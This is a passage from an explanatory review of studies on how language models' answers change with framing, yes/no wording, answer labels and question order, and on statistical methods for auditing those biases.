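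Reasoning before answering may reduce these shifts. With visible reasoning, models chose B in 0.3% of responses to the "you" form and 25% of responses to the "everyone" form. Without it, the rates were 5% and 81%. This comparison is only suggestive because the two groups contain different mixes of models. Elkins and Chun's first paper provides a closer comparison using two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1. The gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates averaged 23 points for the reasoning version and 48 for the non-reasoning version. Reasoning reduced the gap less in other model families, and in some dilemmas it widened the gap.

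### The same probability in different words

Restating a number is less likely to change the meaning. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues wrote 240 situations in health, finance, education and careers, and law. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. One form gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the other gives a 40% chance that it will not. Both end by asking "What should I do?" Each situation appeared with four chances of success, from 20% to 80%.

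Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation changed in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons, nearly always to or from "uncertain". It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63% of comparisons. In about 60% of the changes, the model recommended "uncertain" when the user mentioned success and "no" when the user mentioned failure.

In a smaller run with three models and 32 of the situations, the rate was 37%. It was 34% when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts to sound more like conversation. Sending the same conversational prompt again changed the recommendation 7% of the time, so chance alone does not explain the effect.

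The two forms are logically equivalent, and two annotators checked that each pair kept the same facts and added no emotional cues. But the forms may not be information equivalent, because a user who mentions the 40% chance of failure sounds more worried than one who mentions the 60% chance of success. A human adviser might well respond to that difference, so changing the answer from "uncertain" to "no" for a nervous investor isn't obviously a mistake.

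To test a remedy, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state both probabilities, and answer changes fell from 34% to 6.7%. But the rewriting turned both forms into the same sentence, so the 6.7% is just how often a model changes its answer when asked the same thing again. A company could sensibly build this rewriting into its product, but the result doesn't show whether the models had been reacting to the framing or to the user's apparent worry. A better test would state both probabilities in both forms and change only which one comes first.

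Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, used similar rewordings and found a much smaller effect. In their test, ICE-Guard, models read short cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending, medicine and sentencing, and choose a decision from a fixed list. A typical framing pair contrasts "95% of patients survived the procedure" with "5% of patients died during the procedure". Across 11 models, the decision changed in 5.0% of framing pairs.

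Basu and Chakraborty found that framing had, on average, no effect beyond that of changing punctuation or a single synonym, which altered about 5% of decisions. Finance was the clear exception. Framing changed 20.4% of decisions there (95% confidence interval 14% to 29%) and none in education. The 5% baseline is approximate and can't fit every model, since several changed their decisions less often than that in the actual framing tests.

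Basu and Chakraborty also built 50 framing pairs from real criminal records, and GPT-5.2 changed its decision on eight of them (16%). Across all 11 models, the pooled rate on the invented criminal cases was 1.8%. They take the difference as a sign that the invented cases understate the problem. However, the real-record pairs contrasted the risk of reoffending with the prospect of rehabilitation. This is emphasis framing, which can reasonably change a sentencing decision.

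### When every form has to be right

Unlike opinion questions, the questions in *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) have correct answers, so the study could measure accuracy as well as consistency. It expanded 756 legal, financial, medical and robotics cases into 54,756 questions for nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Some questions suggest the right answer and others a wrong one, either in their wording or in an added premise. Under the study's *strict accuracy* measure, a model gets credit for a case only if it answers every version correctly. Kim and colleagues report that average accuracy can be high even when strict accuracy is near zero.

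Some of that collapse is arithmetic. A case with yes-or-no questions has about 63 versions on average. If a model answers each version correctly with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, its strict accuracy is

$$a^{63}.$$

This is 4% for a model that is right 95% of the time and 53% for one that is right 99% of the time. A model that made occasional random errors would therefore score very badly even if framing had no effect on it. Evidence that framing is responsible would require the errors to cluster on particular forms, such as those that suggest a wrong answer.

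Some versions also differ in meaning. One case concerns a customer who wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed. The correct answer is "yes" to "Is this a courts question?" and "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" But English speakers use "no" in reply to the second question to mean either "no, you're wrong" or "no, it isn't". Another version asks whether this is a courts question based on the customer's dissatisfaction with the closed store. The answer key lists "no", because that fact doesn't support the classification. A model that classifies the case correctly but ignores the stated reason gets this version wrong.

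### Why the estimates differ so much

| Study | Change between forms | Equivalent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* | Approval / forbidding | Mostly not | Gaps from −60 to +25 points |
| Elkins and Chun | Should / should not | No, both can be false | Endorsement from 25% to 40% (US commercial models) |
| Wang and Zhang | "You" / "everyone" | Nearly the same outcomes, different information | Option B from 4.3% to 68.8% |
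| Zhang and colleagues | Chance of success / failure | Logically, yes; information doubtful | 32.4% of recommendations changed; 0.63% reversed |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Positive / negative description | Logically, when restating a figure | 5.0% of decisions changed, against a baseline of about 5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Suggested answer, negation, premise | Often not | Strict accuracy near zero |

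A study's result can depend more on how it counts changes than on how the models behave. In the advice study, the same answers give a change rate of 32.4% if every change of category counts and 0.63% if only reversals count. In Elkins and Chun's first paper, the US commercial models' average endorsement rate rose by 15 points when "should" became "should not", while their average gap between the highest and lowest of the four forms was 36 points. Adding forms to a study can widen this gap but cannot narrow it.

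The answer options also affect how often a model's answer changes with the wording. A model that leans slightly against an investment can choose "uncertain" on one form and "no" on another. If it had to choose between "yes" and "no", it might choose "no" both times or "yes" on one form and "no" on the other. Removing the middle option could therefore raise or lower the flip rate, so there is no simple way to convert flip rates between studies that offer one and studies that don't.

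The test items also differ. Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas without an obvious answer, where a small change in wording can change the response. If the facts of a loan application clearly favour approval, rewording one sentence will rarely change the decision. This may help explain the low flip rate in ICE-Guard, but it can't be the only reason, because the rate also varied from zero to 20% between fields.

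Models differ from one another as well. GPT-4o mini changed 63% of its recommendations in the advice study, and Qwen3-VL-235B changed 22%. But no model has a fixed level of sensitivity that carries over from test to test:

| Model | Ethical dilemmas: average gap, first paper / second paper | ICE-Guard: framing flip rate | Advice: recommendations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 / 18 points | 7% | 23% |
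| GPT-5.2 | 41 / 37 points | 3% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 42 points | 4% | Not tested |

Gemini 3 Flash was the most consistent of the 23 models on the ethical dilemmas, yet it had a higher flip rate than the other two models in ICE-Guard and changed almost a quarter of its advice. The ICE-Guard differences could be due to chance, because each model was tested on only about 100 framing pairs. Its score on the dilemmas rose from 0 to 18 points between the two papers, although correcting for sampling noise reduces the 18 to 7. A company that chose a model using one of these tests could easily have chosen a different model using another.

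The newest models named in these results, from late 2025 and early 2026, include Claude Opus 4.6, which changed 2% of its decisions on ICE-Guard's framing pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which changed 23% of its recommendations in the advice study but never switched between "yes" and "no". Wang and Zhang give results only by family, including 14 Claude models and 18 GPT models. None of the studies reports results for the strongest models available in December 2026. Those models may be steadier, since the small open models did worst on the ethical dilemmas and reasoning often helped, but these experiments don't show by how much.

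## Separating the judgment from the answer word, its position and its label

Some of the shifts in these experiments may have come from the answer format, for instance from a tendency to choose "yes", "disagree" or the letter A. An auditor who wants to know a model's judgment has to remove the effect of such tendencies from its answers, which leaves the model's *stance*.

### A lean toward "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025) that language models tend to answer "no" to moral dilemmas even when the question is reworded so that "no" means something else. Dolan describes their four experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (2025). The first compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest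 against the common good. On the dilemmas, the models recommended inaction more often than people did.

That result is ambiguous by itself. When asked whether a doctor should help a patient die, a model might answer "no" because it favors the cautious choice or because it favors the word "no". In the second experiment, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues worded the same choices in logically equivalent ways. The models favored both inaction and the answer "no", while people did not favor "no". A third experiment, using everyday disputes from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, showed the same pattern. GPT-4o may be an exception, since Cheung and colleagues wrote in their preprint's abstract that it did not share the tendency.

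*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models had a strong bias toward "yes" and others a strong bias toward "no". Such a bias can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, many models favoured "yes" or "maybe" on one test, which raised their scores because a disproportionate number of the correct answers were "yes".

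### Why one flipped question isn't enough

Suppose a model reads "Do you approve of this action? Answer yes or no" and replies "no". It may be against the action, but it may also tend to reject whatever a question proposes, favour the word "no", or pick whichever option comes last. Asking "Do you oppose this action?" helps a little, because a model that is against the action should now say "yes". If it says "no" again, the other three explanations still fit.

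The letters or numbers that label the options may also affect a model's answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about language models' moral judgments could not be upheld.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varies these influences independently to separate them. The study used 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, each a choice between an option with better consequences and one that follows a moral rule. Ten models, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, answered them in 1.35 million calls. The main results cover 18 of the dilemmas, leaving out two about a vet that some models refused to answer too often.

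### The crossed design

**Approve and oppose.** The first step changes one word. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model says "yes" to "Do you approve?", and $p_-$ the probability that it says "no" to "Do you oppose?". Both answers favour the action. Suppose that the model would favour the action with probability $q$ if the format had no influence, and that a pull toward "yes" adds $k$ to the probability of "yes" on either question. Then

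$$p_+ = q + k, \qquad p_- = q - k.$$

Adding the two removes the pull, and subtracting them removes the judgment. This gives Huang's two measures, the stance $z$ and the bias $b$:

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 = 2q - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_- = 2k.$$

The stance runs from −1 (always against the action) to 1 (always in favour). The bias is positive if the model leans toward "yes" and negative if it leans toward "no".

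Suppose a model has $p_+ = 0.8$ and $p_- = 0.4$. Its answers support the action 80% of the time on the "approve" form, but oppose it 60% of the time on the "oppose" form. Its stance is $0.8 + 0.4 - 1 = 0.2$, mildly in favour, and its bias is $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. A study using only one form would report 80% support with "approve" or 40% with "oppose". Averaging the two gives 60%. Using each form equally often is called *counterbalancing*, and it works because a bias that raises measured support on one form lowers it on the other.

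**Printed order.** The second step crosses the two verbs with two printed orders, so that half the forms offer "yes or no" and half offer "no or yes". Let $w$ be the pull toward the word "yes" and $o$ the pull toward whichever answer comes first. The bias in each order is then

$$b_{\text{yes first}} = w + o, \qquad b_{\text{no first}} = w - o.$$

Half the sum of the two biases gives $w$, and half their difference gives $o$.

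Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91 in the ordinary "yes or no" order. Its "yes" rates on the two questions added up to only 9%, whereas a consistent respondent's would add up to 100%. Under Huang's split, −0.70 of the bias comes from the word and −0.21 from the position, since the model also favoured the last option. Printing "no" first would therefore have left a bias of about −0.5. An auditor who only reversed the order would have seen the bias shrink by nearly half and might have attributed the whole bias to position.

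**Labels.** The −0.70 still combines a pull toward the word "no" with a pull toward rejecting what the question proposes. In the third step, the model therefore answers with a letter. In some forms "A" means yes and "B" means no, and in others the letters are swapped. Crossing the letter assignment with the verb and the printed order gives eight forms per dilemma. Averaging over these forms in different ways separates the pulls toward a letter, a position and the *verdict*, which is the yes or no that the letter stands for.

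These are the results for five models with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Bias, "yes or no" order | Word | Position | Verdict, answering with A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

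The two models with the largest bias on the ordinary question show almost no bias toward either verdict when they answer with letters. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, looks balanced on the ordinary question but leans heavily toward whichever letter means "yes". It chose that letter for about 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions, giving an average stance of −0.28.

### Is it really a bias?

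Neutrality can explain only a small part of Sonnet 4.5's lean toward "no". Someone with no view can honestly answer "no" to both questions, but a neutral model should also have chosen the letter that meant "no" on both, which would have produced a large negative number in the last column of the table. The number there is +0.04. With "1" and "2" in place of the letters, it is −0.13, still far from −0.70.

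The exact size of that lean is less certain. Huang's software couldn't classify about a fifth of Sonnet 4.5's replies on the ordinary forms as "yes" or "no", and only 43% of the planned sets of matching forms were complete. The letter result is based on 11 of the 18 dilemmas.

Huang also argues against neutrality on the grounds that models nearly always commit to a course of action when they answer in their own words. But the example prompt in the study's supplement begins "You must decide," which weakens this evidence.

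Luna's +0.42 is harder to interpret. Huang describes it as a component that the ordinary test conceals. If so, something in the ordinary question must cancel it, most obviously a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no". But when Huang used the phrases "I do" and "I do not" as labels, Luna leaned toward "I do" by 0.29. The letters may instead produce the lean, because the model has to translate its answer into a code before giving it. In that case the ordinary question has no hidden bias, and the problem is the letters, which many auditors use to make answers easier to read.

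The result also depends on how the question is flipped. In a further test, Huang replaced the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, so that "yes" meant choosing the other course of action. Luna's lean toward the "yes" verdict fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters and from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers. Neither lower figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. The two Claude models leaned more strongly toward "no", moving from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. There is good evidence that these two models favour "no", but much weaker evidence that Luna favours "yes" in general.

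Reasoning reduces some of these pulls. With 8,000 tokens for reasoning (a token is a word or part of one), Sonnet 4.5's bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. Luna's bias on the ordinary question barely changed as its reasoning setting rose from none to low to high (−0.08, −0.07, −0.09), but its pull toward the "yes" letter fell from +0.42 to +0.32 to +0.22. An auditor who looked only at the ordinary question would have missed that drop.

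Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same 8,000-token budget but typically used seven tokens. An audit should therefore record how much reasoning the model did as well as how much was requested.

### How a firm stance hides the bias

Counterbalancing fully cancels a pull toward "yes" only if the pull can move both answers by the same amount. Suppose a model would favour an action 90% of the time, and the pull is worth 20 points. On the "approve" form, support can rise only 10 points, to 100%, while on the "oppose" form it falls the full 20 points, to 70%. The average is then 85% instead of 90%, and the measured bias, which is the gap between the two forms, is 0.3 instead of 0.4. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, warn that averaging cancels the bias only partly when one phrasing sits at 0% or 100%. They therefore rely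 mainly on replies in which the model restates its judgment freely.

Huang describes the problem with a curve that flattens near both limits:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance on the dilemma as measured by ratings, from −1 to 1. The susceptibility $m$ is how far the form pushes that stance in either direction. The parameter $s$ controls how much the answer varies for a given stance. When $s$ is small, even a mild preference produces the same answer nearly every time.

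Take $m = 0.2$ and $s = 0.1$, and compare two dilemmas.

| | Close call, $\theta = 0.1$ | Firm stance, $\theta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p_+$ | $\sigma(3) = 0.953$ | $\sigma(10) = 0.99995$ |
| $p_-$ | $\sigma(-1) = 0.269$ | $\sigma(6) = 0.998$ |
| Bias $b$ | 0.68 | 0.002 |

The form pushes the model equally hard in both dilemmas, but it changes the answer only in the first, because in the second the model starts too far from the line between the two answers. This effect, called *saturation*, can lead an auditor to see a difference between topics that isn't there. If the first dilemma is about money and the second about medicine, the auditor could easily conclude that wording affects the model's financial judgments but not its medical ones. Saturation could explain some of the gap that Basu and Chakraborty found between finance and education.

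Saturation may also explain why two studies of the same model disagree so much. Haiku 4.5's bias in Huang's study is −0.40, averaged over both printed orders. Huang and Zhang asked 11 models, including Haiku 4.5, whether the narrator's action in 240 short stories was "wrong" or "acceptable". Before applying any pressure, they found a bias of at most 6.6 points in either direction. The models answered most of those stories decisively, and each had already given a verdict earlier in the same conversation, which would also tend to make it less likely to change its answer.

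A small measured bias can therefore mean quite different things:

- GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning off, had 17 of its 18 dilemmas close to the line and still showed almost no pull from the word "yes" or "no". The estimate of $m$ was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.09. This is fairly good evidence of steadiness, though the same model leaned toward the "yes" letter by 0.22.
- Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near the line. The fitted curve suggests that it has a pull toward "no" and a smaller pull toward the first option, which partly offset each other in the ordinary order.
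- Claude Opus 5, at its highest reasoning setting, was so decisive ($s = 0.03$) that the test says little about its susceptibility.

Huang tested the curve by using it to predict Haiku 4.5's average bias on ten new dilemmas before decoding any of the new yes/no answers. The predictions were −0.44 for the word and −0.37 for position, and the results were −0.49 and −0.32. The predictions were close, but assuming that the old averages would carry over would have been more accurate for position and off by only 0.085 for the word. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. The curve is a good explanation of why bias disappears from easy questions, but it is not yet reliable enough to correct the score on a particular question.

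The simplest precaution is to include items that are close calls for the model under test and to report how many there are. Items that look balanced to a person may not qualify, because the model may strongly favor one side.

### Ratings and free text as checks

To estimate $\theta$ without a yes/no question, Huang had the models rate each of the two courses of action separately. If a model rates the action's acceptability 7 out of 10 and the alternative's 4, $\theta$ is 0.3. The 24 rating forms varied the length of the scale, which end meant "acceptable", which course the model rated, and whether the question was about what is acceptable, what is right or what one should do. A habit of giving high numbers mostly cancels out, because it raises both ratings.

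Ratings also have format effects, however. Across the forms, a model's $\theta$ for the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21, and in the median configuration about 90% of that variance came from the form and 10% from chance. Errors of this size matter when $\theta$ is near zero. In the example above, moving $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the bias from 0.68 to 0.37, so an error in the rating can look like a change in susceptibility. A habit of avoiding the ends of the scale would not cancel out either, because it would pull every $\theta$ toward zero and make firm stances look like close calls.

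The ends of a rating scale also hide differences. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which reports experiments on people's attitudes to policy risks, points out that someone who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 may hold a stronger view than the scale can express. It checked for this with a *Tobit model*, a regression that treats an answer at the top of the scale as "at least this much". In one experiment, the treatment raised the share of people at the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In an earlier experiment, the check found no sign of hidden differences. An auditor who uses ratings can easily run the same check.

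The other way to avoid answer options is to let the model answer in its own words. Huang asked the models to state the single course of action they would take. Claude and GPT judges then recorded which course, if any, the model had chosen in each reply. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, added open-text answers to its multiple-choice questions on the grounds that agree/disagree scales are vulnerable to a habit of agreeing.

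Both of Huang's judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the reply had made a decision, not which course it chose. Swapping the order of the two courses in the judges' instructions changed none of 2,257 decisions. Huang then reread 120 of the hardest cases without seeing the judges' answers, and nearly always agreed with them about the direction of a decision, but less often about whether there was one (88% with one judge and 78% with the other).

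This agreement shows that the replies were easy to interpret, but the wording of the dilemma could still have swayed them.

A better test of that is whether different methods find the same stance. For each configuration, Huang correlated the free-text decisions across dilemmas with the ratings, and with the stance $z$ from the counterbalanced yes/no forms. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases. So if a model favours the action in a dilemma by one method, it usually does by the others too. But the correlation would be the same if free text made a model more cautious by a constant amount on every dilemma. An auditor who needs to know *how often* a model favours an action, and not just in which cases it is more likely to, should therefore compare the averages too.

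Judges cause more problems when they give scores. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends or partners, had two judges score the same replies. One rarely gave a zero, and gave a neutral score to replies that the other treated as keeping a proper distance. That raised the scores in the control condition and left less room for the treatment to raise them further. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, but 128 of 160 comparisons between treatment and control were significant with one judge and 78 with the other. For both Claude models, the second judge's scores reversed the direction of the effect on all three dimensions. Asking a judge which option was chosen in a reply, as Huang did, avoids this problem.

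### Eighteen dilemmas

The 1.35 million calls show precisely how these models answer 18 particular dilemmas, but they are much weaker evidence of how the models answer others. The 18 dilemmas contain only 12 different stories, because six are second or third versions of a story already in the set. For example, two versions may differ in whether the decision is to act or to refrain. The dilemmas are also published, so they may have been in the models' training data.

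Most auditors will have more items and far fewer calls. Eight forms per item are enough to cross the verb, the printed order and the letters, and four are enough if the model answers in words. If even that is too many, free-text answers to a sample of the items will show whether the short answers can be trusted, provided the auditor also reads some of the replies that the judges marked as undecided.

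## Effects of question order and of the model's own earlier answers

Most of the experiments described so far give the model one question at a time. In a survey or a long chat, earlier questions can change the answer to a later one, as they did in the 1948 experiment about communist reporters.

A split ballot can test for order effects by varying the order of the questions and keeping their wording the same. A random half of the respondents answers question A and then question B, and the other half answers B and then A. If the two halves' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the order caused the difference.

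### Clinton and Gore

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton was "honest and trustworthy", and asked the same about his vice president, Al Gore. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give these results:

| | "Yes" when the question came first | "Yes" when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
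| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore's lead shrank from 18 points to 3. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order* calls this an *assimilation effect*, meaning that the order makes the answers to neighbouring questions more alike. A *contrast effect* makes them less alike. For example, in a 1995 poll with the same wording, Bob Dole led Newt Gingrich among people with an opinion by 21 points when each was asked about first and by 31 when each was asked about second.

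Question order doesn't always affect answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel two questions about political solidarity, with reference to Germany and Europe, and found no order effect. Order effects may also be weaker on familiar topics. Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, cite two field experiments from the 1988 and 1992 American presidential elections, in which order effects on people's views of the issues shrank as election day approached.

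### The QQ equality

Wang and Busemeyer also derived a precise prediction about order effects, the *QQ equality* (short for "quantum question"). It concerns people who give mixed answers, yes to one question and no to the other. Their combined share should be the same in both orders:

$$P_{AB}(A\text{ yes}, B\text{ no}) + P_{AB}(A\text{ no}, B\text{ yes}) = P_{BA}(A\text{ yes}, B\text{ no}) + P_{BA}(A\text{ no}, B\text{ yes})$$

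The subscript gives the order of the questions. The left side minus the right side is called $q$, so the prediction is $q = 0$. An invented example shows that this leaves plenty of room for order effects:

| | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| A yes, B no | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| A no, B yes | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| No to both | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| All mixed answers | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Support for A | 0.50 | 0.62 |
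| Support for B | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Support for A rises by 12 points when B comes first, but the mixed answers add up to 0.40 either way.

The prediction comes from *quantum cognition*, which uses the mathematics of quantum theory to model judgment. It does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer (Busemeyer and Wang, 2015). In the simplest version, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1 on a flat page, and each question has two perpendicular axes, one for yes and one for no. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis, and giving the answer moves the arrow onto the axis. If the two "yes" axes are at an angle $\varphi$, the second answer differs from the first with probability $\sin^2\varphi$, whichever question came first and whatever the first answer was. The share of mixed answers (one yes and one no) is therefore the same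 in both orders. Wang and Busemeyer prove that this equality also holds in models with more dimensions.

The equality has held up well in surveys. Among people who answered yes or no to both the Clinton and Gore questions, 22.1% gave mixed answers in one order and 22.5% in the other. The closeness of that match is partly luck, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. Broader evidence comes from 70 experiments in national American surveys, most with more than 1,000 people. For each experiment, Busemeyer and Wang plot how much the order changed one kind of mixed answer against how much it changed the other. The two changes should cancel, and their correlation was −0.82. There would be no such correlation if the surveys satisfied the equality only because order made no difference.

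The equality failed badly for a pair of questions about admitting the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson to the Hall of Fame. Mixed answers made up 34% of responses in one order and 19% in the other. Before asking about each player, the interviewers had read a sentence about his gambling scandal, and Wang and Busemeyer point out that their derivation assumes only the first answer changes the context of the second question. This is a reasonable explanation, though they gave it after the poll was published.

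Good agreement with the equality doesn't establish the quantum account. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that plain repetition also satisfies it. Suppose respondents repeat their first answer with probability $r$ and otherwise consider the second question afresh. If $u$ and $v$ are the shares who say yes to A and to B when each comes first, the share of mixed answers is

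$$(1-r)\,[\,u(1-v) + v(1-u)\,],$$

which stays the same when $u$ and $v$ trade places. Repetition isn't a good explanation of the human results, because it predicts larger order effects where the two questions start further apart, and Kang notes that the survey data show almost no such relationship (a correlation of 0.04). It does prove that a respondent can pass the test for quite ordinary reasons.

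The quantum account also has trouble when a third question repeats the first. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* describes how people asked question A, then B, then A again typically repeat their first answer to A. In the flat-page model with axes 45 degrees apart, they would do so only half the time. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* concludes that the standard version can't account for both order effects and other basic properties of repeated answers without modification.

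### Applying the equality to a language model

Kang's study, published in July 2026, tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with its reasoning switched off. Of the 18 pairs of questions, ten came from old surveys and five were new. The other three were survey pairs with the names changed (for example, from Clinton and Gore to Tony Blair and Gordon Brown) to check for memorised poll results.

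Kang read the model's answer probabilities instead of sampling replies. Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer. Kang then inserted each answer in turn as the model's own reply, asked the second question, and weighted the two results by the probabilities of the first answers. This gave the shares of all four answer pairs in each question order. For the 13 question pairs that used the letters A and B as answers, Kang also swapped the letters' meanings and averaged the results.

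With a plain instruction to answer, five pairs satisfied the equality to within 2 percentage points and 13 violated it. Kang repeated eight of the pairs with an instruction to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the original survey. Of these, two satisfied the equality and six violated it.

These counts are weak evidence of how the model forms judgments, because its answers had almost no spread. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the readings gave one answer a probability above 99%. This saturation can also hide a bias toward "yes" or "no". With the survey instruction, seven of the eight pairs were still saturated.

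This makes the test unreliable. A model that always answers "yes" passes because it never gives mixed answers, so both sides of the equality are zero. A model that always says yes to A and no to B also passes, with 100% on both sides. If a model is certain of every answer, it gives mixed answers either always or never in each order, so $q$ can only be 0, 1 or −1. Changing a single answer can then move $q$ from 0, a perfect pass, to 1 or −1, the worst possible failure. When Kang changed the instruction, $q$ for one question pair went from −0.01 to −1.00.

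Another pair passed even though order strongly affected the answers. With A first, the model answered yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time. With B first, it always answered no to both. Neither order produced mixed answers, so $q$ was zero.

The assignment of letters also affected the results. On what is evidently the Clinton and Gore pair, $q$ was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is far from both values. Swapping the letters changed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs.

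The audit is better evidence that question order affects this model's answers than of any deeper pattern. In 14 of the 18 pairs, the shifts in the two questions' answers added up to more than 30 points, and in the other four they added up to less than 3. Kang recommends checking that a model's answers have enough spread before interpreting them as if they came from a population.

An audit should also not assume that models are more sensitive to order than people. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) describes an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing. Randomising whether the "near" or "far" question came first significantly changed the estimated effect of proximity in all four models tested, but did not significantly change the human estimate. However, the study did not directly compare the models' shifts with the human one, and the human margin of error was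 wide enough to include the shifts of two of the models.

### How one answer steers the next

Kang's procedure depends on how a model behaves after it has given an answer. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, November 2026) isolates this behavior in 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions for each of four kinds of subject. The questions about chess, for example, included "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" With 120 subjects, including chess, tomatoes, penguins and politicians, this gave 3,600 ordered pairs of questions.

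For each pair, Armstrong inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question, kept the rest of the conversation identical, and measured the answer to the second. Changing that one word moved the probability of "yes" on the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

The second answer often moved the opposite way from the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, an inserted "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely in only 19% of pairs. This can be coherent, since someone who has just called chess a sport has some reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But an auditor can't correct for earlier answers by assuming that models repeat them.

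Armstrong measured the shifts in *log-odds*, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which can reveal influence even on an answer that is nearly certain. A drop of 2.3 in log-odds takes a probability of 50% down to about 9%, but takes 99.9% down only to 99%. In about two-thirds of the test pairs for post-trained models, the model gave its answer to the second question at least 99% probability when asked that question alone. Much of the influence could therefore change the model's probabilities without changing the answer a user sees.

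To find where the influence comes from, Armstrong looked at the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that each layer updates as the model processes the text. Armstrong subtracted the state after an inserted "No" from the state after an inserted "Yes" to get a direction in the space of those numbers, and averaged these directions over many questions into one shared direction per model. Armstrong then held the state's component along that direction at a fixed average value, across a band of layers, while the model processed the conversation.

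This left at most 17% of the influence in any model, whereas doing the same with a random direction left 75% or more in the post-trained models. None of the subjects in the test had been used to choose the direction, so the result is strong evidence that the direction carries the influence of the earlier answer.

Removing the direction can change the judgment that an auditor wants to measure, because the direction apparently also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Armstrong avoided most of the damage to general performance by leaving the first token of the text untouched. With that change, 16 of the 19 post-trained models gave the same answer as before to at least 90% of standalone questions, but the other three kept only 60%, 66% and 78% of their answers.

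Training and the prompt both affect how the rest of the network responds to the direction. Armstrong compared three base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training always increased the share of questions on which a push toward "Yes" made the next answer more negative. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Kang tested, an inserted "Yes" made a second "yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when the model played a survey respondent and in 81% when it was a "helpful assistant". This may help explain why Kang's results changed so much with the instruction, although the two studies used different prompts.

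Armstrong inserted the first answers, so some were answers the model would almost never have given. Neither study let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Neither tested the leading commercial models, so the size of the effect in those systems remains unknown.

### When to use a conversation

Separate calls are still the right way to measure single answers. Putting twenty items into one prompt saves money but lets earlier answers influence later ones, which may hide or create a framing effect. Altering the model's internal state is no substitute for separate calls, because it can disturb the answers and most outside auditors of commercial models cannot do it.

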